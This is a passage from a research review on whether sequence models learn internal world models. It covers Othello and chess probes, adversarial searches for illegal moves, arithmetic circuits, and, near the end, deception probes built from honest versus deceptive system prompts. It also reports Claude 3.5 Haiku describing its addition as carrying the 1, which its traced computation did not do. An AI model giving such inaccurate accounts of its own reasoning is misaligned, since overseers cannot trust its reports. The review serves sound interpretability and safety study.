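The compression test is strict, because one disagreement anywhere in 30 long continuations counts as a complete failure. A model that wrongly rejected one step in 1,000, at random, would fail about 78% of the pairs if the continuations were 50 steps long. The random-walk model's compression score is 1.00 when the test covers only the next step and falls to 0.50 over longer continuations, so some of its failures may come from rare errors that accumulate. This strictness makes the score of 0.98 for synthetic Othello more impressive.

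The scores also depend on which legal moves are common in the training data. A model trained on shortest routes should give a legal but pointless turn a very low probability, which the 0.01 threshold counts as a rejection. In human games, two orders of moves can lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength, so a good predictor should expect different next moves. The causal state of a human game, as defined in the previous section, therefore includes more than the board, and the championship network's compression score of 0.00 is partly to be expected.

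The detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal steps, but the championship network still fails it. After a few random moves the game no longer looks like a championship game, but a network that had learned the rules should still make legal moves. The network trained on synthetic games completes at least 96% of its games legally however many detours there are, even when each detour is the legal move to which it gives the lowest probability. Edits to the board also work well on this network.

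Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes to find out whether its mistakes were occasional slips. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not random slips.

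The study also tested language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. It often accepted a new statement after one set of clues but rejected the same statement after another set that left the same arrangements possible.

### What a trained model brings to a new task

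*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sequence models can use what they have learned for more than predicting sequences, as someone who understands the mechanics of planetary motion can do more than predict orbits. The researchers fine-tune a trained model on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then examine its outputs on new inputs. These outputs reveal the model's inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the examples equally well.

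For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled move sequences. They repeated this for 100 different sets of labels. With x and x′ as two move sequences, they calculated

R-IB = how often the predictions for x and x′ agree, when both lead to the same board

D-IB = 1 − how often they agree, when x and x′ lead to different boards.

They rescaled both measures so that a score of 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. The measures depend only on whether two boards are the same, so the scores don't depend on whether the network represents discs as black and white or as mine and yours.

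A 12-layer transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. The same architecture with random initial parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made the transformer worse at separating different ones. In four other types of network, training on Othello raised R-IB and lowered D-IB, so those networks became more likely to give two boards the same label whether or not the boards were the same.

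The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, many of its boards were wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board.

A transformer can reread all the earlier moves at each step, so its last layer needs only the current legal moves, even though boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. This may explain much of the result. Edits to the board work in Othello-GPT's middle layers but fail in the last ones, so the network has probably finished using the board by then. A new task with 100 examples is probably easiest to learn from the information in the last layer. Attaching the new task's output to a middle layer would test this explanation.

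Vafa and colleagues report that these networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. It would be worth running the test on Othello-GPT before concluding that it doesn't reuse its board representation. The scores are still useful in practice, because networks with higher scores were also better at learning functions of the board, such as which player has more discs.

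### Orbits without gravity

For their physics experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model learned from 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that looked up the two nearest known examples, using the true positions, velocities and masses, did well.

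In a larger version, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in many solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model that had access to the true state.

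Newton's law isn't necessary for predicting these orbits. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so each planet followed one of Kepler's ellipses, and its own mass had almost no effect on its path. Training on such data therefore gives a network little incentive to represent that mass. Vafa and colleagues tried to account for this. In the solar-system experiment, they rescaled the forces within each orbit. In the larger experiment, they gave the model two correct force values from every test orbit, which in principle were enough to infer the effect of the masses. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

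The model therefore doesn't naturally extend its knowledge of orbits to forces. A probe would be better suited to testing whether its activations contain the planets' positions and velocities. The study instead tests whether the model can easily use such information for a new task, and a model may be unable to do that even if it uses the information for its original task.

### How Othello-GPT arrives at its moves

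If Othello-GPT always worked out the board first and the legal moves from it, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues looked, for each board position, for the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network's top moves were exactly the legal ones. They found the top moves at each layer by applying the network's final matrix to that layer's output, which shows the moves the network would predict if it stopped there.

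Early in the game, the probes usually read the whole board correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the moves became correct. From about move 30, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, there were also more positions in which the probes never read the whole board correctly.

Requiring a probe to get all 64 squares right is demanding. If it were 99.6% accurate per square and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only 77% of the time. But the result was similar when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

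They suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves late in the game. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be playable, so the network might only need to know that an empty square has certain discs around it. Edits to the board still control the predicted moves after move 30, so the network still uses the board. It may run several mechanisms in parallel, or make a rough prediction in the early layers and use the board to refine it in later ones.

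Othello-GPT may also work out the board piecemeal. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 (a username) and colleagues, which found that the network's computations resemble a "bag of heuristics", as other researchers found for arithmetic in language models. The best guess of jylin04's group was that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. One such rule might be that if Black has just played C5, D5 was white and E5 was black, then D5 is now black.

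Local rules can be exact. Othello's rule for legal moves is equivalent to a list of 960 patterns, one for each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. A network that checked all of them would find exactly the legal moves on any board, without using one general procedure for all cases.

Working out the colours from the list of moves is harder, because one disc can flip many times and each flip depends on earlier ones. An 8-layer network can't replay 60 moves one after another, so it has to work out many changes in parallel. Shortcuts that are usually right would save the most computation at this step. The analysis of heuristics is therefore better evidence about how the network builds its board than about whether it has one.

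### Searching for positions that break the model

All these tests sample positions or continuations more or less at random. An adversary can instead search for positions where a model is most likely to fail, as Balogh and Jelasity (2026) do for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal move proves it unsound.

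One study trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, using four training methods on each of six sets of chess games. Three sets contained random legal games, and three contained games by people or chess programs. The first method was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second taught the model the full set of legal continuations at each step. The other two added a board probe to each of these and trained it together with the network. On unseen games, models trained on the small sets made legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time, and those trained on the largest sets did so 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

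The adversary plays White, and the model replies as Black. The strongest adversary considers each of its legal moves a and chooses the one with the highest

f(a) = max over illegal replies b of p(b | game so far, a),

where p is the model's own probability for the reply. The adversary always obeys the rules and wins if the model breaks them. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 such games from openings of ten moves taken from each model's training data.

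No model was sound. The strongest adversary made the next-token model trained on 10 million random games fail in 97.2% of games. The equivalent model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in about 39%, partly because those openings led to familiar positions. When the games began with 60 random moves instead, it failed in 86.4%. The table compares the strongest adversary with other ways of choosing White's moves.

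| How White chooses a legal move | Random games: model fails (%) | Lichess, after 60 random moves: model fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97.2 | 86.4 |
| At random | 67.3 | 49.5 |
| Makes the board probe as wrong as possible | 54.1 | 24.5 |
| Takes the move the model finds least likely | 51.6 | 37.4 |
| Takes the move the model finds most likely | 17.2 | 35.1 |

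The 97.2% includes the roughly 45% of games in which the model made an illegal move and the roughly 50% in which it predicted that the game was over when it wasn't. Balogh and Jelasity reasonably count both as breaking the rules, but a wrong ending is weaker evidence about whether the model knows where the pieces are. Many models also failed suddenly after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data. This could be a problem with long sequences rather than with chess.

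Even so, 45% is far more than would be expected from the model's record on ordinary games, where 99.86% of its moves were legal. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games in which it played 50 moves. The adversary evidently finds kinds of position that the model handles badly. The results were similar for another 24 models with a different architecture, LLaMA.

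A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square, or to move one of its opponent's pieces, must have the board wrong. More often, the models chose a piece that couldn't legally make the move, for example because the move failed to block a check, or broke a more complicated rule, such as the one against moving a king next to the opposing king. A model could make these mistakes even with every piece in the right place on its internal board.

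### Perpendicular gradients

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board state their probes decode has little causal role. The adversary designed to confuse the probe made it less accurate, but was less effective against the model than random moves. Training the probe together with the network brought the probe's accuracy close to 100% without making the models much sounder.

They then compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction of change in the activations that would most increase the probe's error, and the other is the direction that would most increase the error of the predicted move. If the predictions depended on the board state decoded by the probe, one might expect the two directions to overlap. Their average cosine distance was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically be about as close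 to perpendicular.

This seems to conflict with Karvonen's successful edits of chess models he trained on the same Lichess games. But those edits worked in the middle layers and had almost no effect at the last one.

The last layer is therefore a poor place to test for a causal link, because the network has to combine the squares into legal moves before that point. A model that relied entirely on its internal board could still have perpendicular gradients there. Training a probe at the last layer may have failed to help for the same reason, since it pushes the network to keep a copy of the board where no later layer can use it.

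The probes also labelled the pieces by fixed colour, which in Othello made the board harder to read than labelling them "mine" and "yours" did. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations. Their results are good evidence that the board read at the last layer doesn't control the moves, but they leave open whether a board in the middle layers does. Comparing the gradients at every layer, with probes for "mine" and "yours", would be a fairer test.

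### Is a piecemeal board still a board?

One can accept all these failures and still say that a network has a world model, just as a street map with some wrong streets is still a map. Chawla and colleagues' definition requires only that the activations be sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state, even if the network computes that state inelegantly or applies the rules imperfectly. If a thousand local rules all write to the same representation of D5, and everything that depends on D5 reads from it, the network represents D5.

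Alternatively, the network might have no shared representation. Each local rule might use a separate encoding of the facts it needs, and a probe might combine these into a board even though the network never does. The two possibilities lead to different predictions, but legal-move rates and probe accuracy can't distinguish between them.

Edits can test whether the network has one shared representation of the board. If it has a single representation of square D5, changing it should change every move that depends on D5 and no others. If each rule uses its own version of D5, an edit should change only some of those moves. In the synthetic Othello network, edits along a single direction leave almost no errors in the predicted moves, which is strong evidence for a shared board. Most of these edits were on ordinary positions, so repeating them on positions chosen by an adversary would be useful.

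Researchers could also test compression inside the network by taking two orders of moves that lead to the same board and copying the middle-layer activations from one to the other. Because the board is the same, the predicted legal moves should not change. The copy has to come late enough that the remaining layers no longer depend on the earlier moves, which in Othello is after about the fifth block.

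The illegal moves may be the most useful evidence. When an adversary forces the network to predict one, researchers can read the board from the middle layers and check whether the move would be legal on that board. If so, the network has probably applied the rules correctly to a wrong board, and correcting the wrong square with an edit should make the next prediction legal. If the board is right and the move is still illegal, the network either misapplies the rules or uses a shortcut that bypasses the board. Balogh and Jelasity made a similar comparison at the last layer. When the adversary that targets the probe forced an illegal move from the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the move was legal on the probe's board only 14% of the time.

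Researchers could test whether a network has learned a general rule for legal moves or a list of patterns by removing one pattern from the training data. They might exclude every game with a capture of five discs along the top edge, retrain the network and test it on such captures. A network that learned each pattern separately could not have learned this one, even if it represented the board perfectly.

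## Looking for toy-model findings in large language models

Researchers can remove one pattern from an Othello network's training data and retrain the network. They can't realistically do that with a large language model, so they have to decide how much they can infer about it from toy-model results. They can use a toy-model result as proof that something is possible, as a prediction about large models, or as a test of a method, and each use requires different evidence.

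Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences alone can produce an internal representation of the board that the network uses. One correct example is enough to refute the claim that such training never produces representations like this, even if the toy model barely resembles a language model. But it doesn't show how often this happens, or whether it happens in any model people use.

A prediction based on a toy model needs evidence from the large model. Researchers should state a falsifiable prediction before examining the large model, and test it with interventions as well as probes. The prediction is more credible if the toy finding holds across different architectures, datasets and random seeds, because the large model will differ in all of these.

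To test a method for finding concepts, researchers need toy models where they already know the right answer, including some that lack the concept in question. In Othello without flips, for example, probes recover the checkerboard pattern of colours perfectly, but the network doesn't need to represent colour separately from location, so a method that reports a colour concept there is too lenient. The toy model also has to be difficult in the same way as the large model. Board games may be unusually hard for sparse autoencoders, so an autoencoder's score on Othello is a poor guide to its performance on text.

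### Addition on a clock face

The best-studied prediction from toy models concerns arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. They used the equivalent of a 113-hour clock and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

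The trained network places each number a on several circles, at the points

(cos w_k a, sin w_k a), with w_k = 2πk/113.

On each circle, call the angles of the two numbers θ and φ. The network combines them with the standard identity

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

and the matching one for the sine, which amounts to adding the angles. The score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of

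cos(w_k(a + b − c))

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle would leave close rivals. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, however, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

These five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. This explanation is about as complete as any yet given for a trained network.

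But a small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock. It requires multiplying the sines and cosines of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. When they trained a network with constant attention on a clock of 59 hours, it averaged the two points instead:

½[(cos wa, sin wa) + (cos wb, sin wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

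The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza. It works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

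This weakness makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. On one circle, they give the answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in the network with constant attention. On each, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, but all three together gave it 91.4% of the time, because each circle is inaccurate on different pairs of inputs. Changing the network's width or attention strength can switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks learn neither.

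Both algorithms begin by placing numbers on circles, so a researcher who found such circles in a language model would not yet know how the model adds.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this structure in three language models that nobody had trained specifically on arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate the activations for a number a by multiplying a fitted matrix by a short list of functions:

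a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry gives a number's position along a line, and the others give its position on circles. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so this representation is called a generalized helix.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations at that number with those the helix predicts for the right one. They then measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.

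| What they put in | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix (9 functions) | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| First 9 principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with 9 terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does nearly as well as the real activations and better than the alternatives of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect, so the formula can't fit just anything. For division and multiplication, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the models' representations of numbers contain something the helix leaves out.

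Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the helix for the sum restored the right answer better than 27 principal components did.

The toy results therefore correctly predicted circles for the two numbers and for their sum. They didn't predict the line, and the small network's periods are unrelated to decimal digits, whereas the large models' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit numbers written in base 10. The most distinctive part of the Clock, multiplying sines and cosines, is still unconfirmed. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does this but could not isolate the step. They also found that the helix for the sum has less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the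 other two models, and they suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods used at once.

### Hundreds of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion from an overlapping set of models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). They studied all four basic arithmetic operations. They located the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic by swapping activations between prompts. When they replaced everything else with its average activation, these parts retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the middle and late feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

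Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of some answers, and together they favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They listed such patterns and counted a neuron as matching one when the prompts that most strongly activated the neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the pattern covers. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one pattern.

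Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model still solved many of the problems that fit the pattern, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. Problems that the model got wrong didn't have fewer matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

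Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in training and found that the heuristics accumulated gradually. The small network instead memorised its examples first and then replaced them with a general method. However, the earliest version of Pythia they examined was from step 23,000 of 143,000, so they could have missed an earlier change.

The helix and the heuristics partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons vary with a, b and a + b in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows the cycle of 2, but Nikankin and colleagues also count it as a heuristic. They accept that language models use periodic features but consider them only part of the explanation.

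Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons work through a shared representation of the sum. For addition in GPT-J, the evidence suggests they do, since inserting a helix for a + b recovers the right answer. The model could still build that helix with hundreds of small rules. Othello-GPT may well be similar, with one shared board that the network builds piece by piece.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

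A third method doesn't require researchers to guess the form of the representation first. *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build a replacement model by swapping a language model's feed-forward layers for a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. Like a sparse autoencoder, this component has learned features, and researchers can trace which features influence which others on a given prompt.

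Researchers have applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The model computes 36 + 59 along parallel routes. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In another, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. Together, these routes give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its output described the school method of carrying the 1, but the traced calculation did not include that method.

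All three analyses find some features that track a number's approximate size and others that repeat in cycles, such as the last digit. In the helix, these correspond roughly to the line and the shorter circles. None of the analyses finds the digit-by-digit procedure that children learn. They differ on how the features combine, and each is limited by its method. A replacement model only approximates the original, the heuristics depend on a list of patterns drawn up by people, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the form of the helix. The language models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier. The two studies of open models also used numbers that fit in a single token, and according to both papers, a model that reads one digit at a time may add differently.

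Haiku also uses its addition features in situations that the toy models never face. The "6 plus 9" feature is active in tables of astronomical observations, where Haiku has to predict when a measurement ended. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to a year that ends in 9 gives one that ends in 5, and Haiku predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. A network trained only on sums never has to recognise that a citation calls for addition, so studying it can't show how a language model does this.

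### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose the name "Marta Voss" appears early in a text and "Marta" comes up again. The head attends to the token that followed the first "Marta" and raises the probability of "Voss". It can find this token because a head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding token to each position. The mechanism works for names that never occurred in training, so it isn't a memorised list of word pairs.

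Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Olsson and colleagues (2022) for the finding that induction heads are the main driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for this in small attention-only transformers, which they got by changing the networks themselves, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. Induction heads appear at about the same point in training as in-context learning sharply improves, but something else that develops then could cause the improvement.

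A stronger test would switch off the induction heads in a large trained model and compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of other heads. It would also need tasks that require more than copying. Induction heads copy by definition, so a loss of accuracy at copying a name would be little evidence that the same heads also help the model infer a new task from a few examples.

### World states in models trained on text

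Yuan and Søgaard trained well-known language model architectures, such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to play Othello. Their main comparison of internal representations used versions trained only on Othello moves. It therefore tests whether the Othello result depends on the architecture, but it can't show what a language model learns about the world from text.

Earlier language training mostly made the seven models worse at predicting Othello moves. After training on the full set of championship games, five of them made more illegal moves if they had first been trained on text. For GPT-2, the rate rose from 5.6% to 13.6%. With only 2,000 synthetic games, six of the seven did worse after language training, and Mistral was the exception. With the full synthetic set, the difference disappeared. The input consisted only of tokens for squares, so a model could not easily connect it with text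 about Othello from its earlier training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the same models can track a situation described in words.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) come closer to answering that question. Using tasks about beakers and text adventures, they found both probe and causal evidence in models that had first learned from ordinary text. But they had trained the models further on these small worlds, and their probe recovered the states far less accurately than probes recovered Othello-GPT's board.

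That difference is hard to interpret, because prediction depends on the state to different degrees in the two tasks. Nearly every prediction in Othello depends on the colours of several discs. In ordinary text, a writer may mention that a beaker is empty and never return to it, so a model that doesn't retain this fact will predict the rest of the text almost as well. If networks keep mainly what prediction requires, language models should represent some parts of a described situation well and others hardly at all. Researchers could test this by comparing how well models represent facts that later sentences often depend on and facts that later sentences rarely depend on.

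### One network, two sets of rules

Researchers can also make the toys more like language models. A language model learns from texts that follow different and sometimes contradictory rules, whereas Othello-GPT learned a single game. Chawla and colleagues therefore trained 8-layer networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each. They combined standard Othello, which they call Classic, with one of three variants:

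- NoMidFlip flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out, allows moves next to a player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board.
- Iago has the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

They scored the predictions with

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the ideal prediction, Q is the network's prediction, U gives every move the same probability, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. Perfect prediction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every mixed network scored above 0.98 on both of its games.

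Chawla and colleagues then edited the board of one game with a probe trained on another, and these edits worked almost as well as edits with the matching probe. This is unsurprising for Classic and NoMidFlip, whose probe directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers. The similarity is only about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank, but an edit along one probe's direction still moves the activations about two thirds as far along the other's. Chawla and colleagues applied the edits at all eight layers and acknowledge that this may be stronger than necessary. The result shows that the two boards share much of their representation, but the directions may not be interchangeable in weaker edits.

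The same moves may be legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and the best prediction then combines the legal moves of both games. The more often a square's state differs between the two games, the more the network's representations of it differ (R² = 0.95 at the last layer). The network infers which game is more likely mainly using the feed-forward parts of layers 4 and 5 and one attention head in layer 5.

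Chawla and colleagues steered these components on openings that were legal in both games, and measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Without steering, the Classic-only moves received 48% of this probability. Steering towards Classic raised their share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 in the same way had no effect.

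Switching the circuit off lowered the total probability of legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964. But it raised the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. If a language model has similar circuits, tests on ordinary prompts could easily miss them, and researchers would have to look for inputs on which two sets of rules disagree.

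The network doesn't always represent both boards. Random DelFlank games almost never remain legal in Classic beyond about move 12, so a longer sequence that is legal in both games is almost certainly from Classic. On such sequences, the layer-5 probe was about 99% accurate for the Classic board but only 67% for the DelFlank board. Steering at layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. For this pair, the network evidently selects one game in an early layer, and steering at layer 5, which worked for NoMidFlip, has almost no effect.

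Iago tests whether the network recognises the same game under different tokens. The probe directions for Classic and Iago have a similarity of about 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after Chawla and colleagues found the best rotation at each layer. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment, so 0.68 is the fair baseline for the 0.98 result, rather than zero. Random directions score this high because a rotation of a 512-dimensional space can map any set of perpendicular directions exactly onto any other set of the same size, and the 192 probe directions constrain the rotation only loosely.

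Chawla and colleagues got better evidence from a separate experiment, in which they fitted a single rotation to pairs of Classic and Iago activations from all layers together. They then gave the network new Classic games and rotated the activations at one layer. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whereas without the rotation α was −2.9. The later layers can evidently use the rotated board as an Iago board.

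Chawla and colleagues intend these networks mainly for checking interpretability methods before using them on models where the answer is unknown. They tested only one size of network, with two games at a time in equal amounts. A language model learns from many overlapping sets of rules, some very rare, so it is uncertain whether it shares and separates them in the same way.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

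Toy findings would carry over more easily if different networks tended to learn the same representations. Chawla and colleagues cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), a conjecture that diverse training drives networks towards representations with the same geometry. One argument for it is that networks that learn from the same world are exposed to the same structure, and there may be only a few efficient ways to represent it. The helices in three separately trained language models and the rotation between Classic and Iago both fit this idea.

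Yuan and Søgaard offer further support. For seven pairs of their Othello models, they fitted a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to the other's. The cosine similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%. But they had trained these models on only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many synthetic games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The high similarity therefore can't mean that the models share an accurate representation of the board. They may share something simpler, such as a representation of which squares are occupied. As with Iago, fitting the map also raises the similarity, and a comparison with untrained networks would show by how much.

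Chawla and colleagues also cite Hua and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on Othello in several artificial "languages". The representations aligned across languages only when the languages shared some tokens. This doesn't contradict the Iago result, where the two representations also aligned only after a rotation. Those two count as the same only if one ignores the rotation.

Modular addition raises a similar question about whether different networks learn the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier results in which one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, while simple feed-forward networks used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. The paper nevertheless proposes that one abstract algorithm covers these cases.

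*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar reconciliation for multiplication. Networks trained to multiply on a clock face seemed to use every frequency, while those trained to add used only a few. The difference disappears if one writes each number as a power of a fixed base and labels it by its exponent. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying then means adding exponents, and in these terms the multiplication network also uses only a few frequencies. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the representation looked complicated because researchers had described it in the wrong terms.

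Networks look more alike when described more abstractly, but abstract descriptions also predict less. "The network adds using circles" is true of both the Clock and the Pizza, but a researcher can't use it to predict which numbers the network will confuse or what an edit will do. Networks with the same geometry can also differ in ability. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle, as larger models do, but can't calculate with it.

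## Probing and steering frontier models

For Othello-GPT, a short program gives the true colour of every square after every move. No similar program exists for conversations with a language model. Suppose a model writes that a company's accounts are in order. Whether this is true depends on the accounts, but it is a lie only if the model represents the accounts as wrong, and researchers can't determine that from a set of rules. Researchers who want to probe for lying have to decide what counts as a lie before they can label any activation vectors.

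Researchers can label some abstract concepts, such as places and dates, almost as reliably as board squares, because they can look up a city's latitude in an atlas or the year of a battle in an encyclopedia. Truth is easier to label than deception but harder than places and dates, because people disagree about many statements and a model may have learned the wrong answer.

### Labels from other models and from instructions

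Researchers often use another language model to label the data for their probes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using pairs of situations that GPT-4o had generated for earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues. In a low-stakes situation, a user might want help designing a park, while in a high-stakes one, the user might want to know whether a dam will fail. GPT-4o also labelled the 2,984 real conversations in the test set. If it consistently mislabels some kind of danger as low-stakes, a probe can learn the same mistake and still get a perfect score.

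Labels can also come from instructions. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, includes templates for prompting a model to answer a question normally or to work a named concept into its answer, even if the answer isn't fully coherent. A label taken from such a prompt describes the instruction, which the model may not have followed.

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio reused a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. In each pair of prompts, the system prompt (the instructions before the user's first message) describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers begin the assistant's reply with the start of a true one, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe reads activations only at these words, which are the same in both versions. Researchers can then subtract the average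 activation vector after the honest prompt from the average after the deceptive one, as Karvonen did with weak and strong chess players. Whatever the two versions share cancels out, but the difference contains everything that changes with the instruction, which may include an intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

In Othello, researchers can work out from the rules what else a probe might have learned, such as who placed a disc, but with a language model they have to guess.

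### Truth probes on new topics and phrasings

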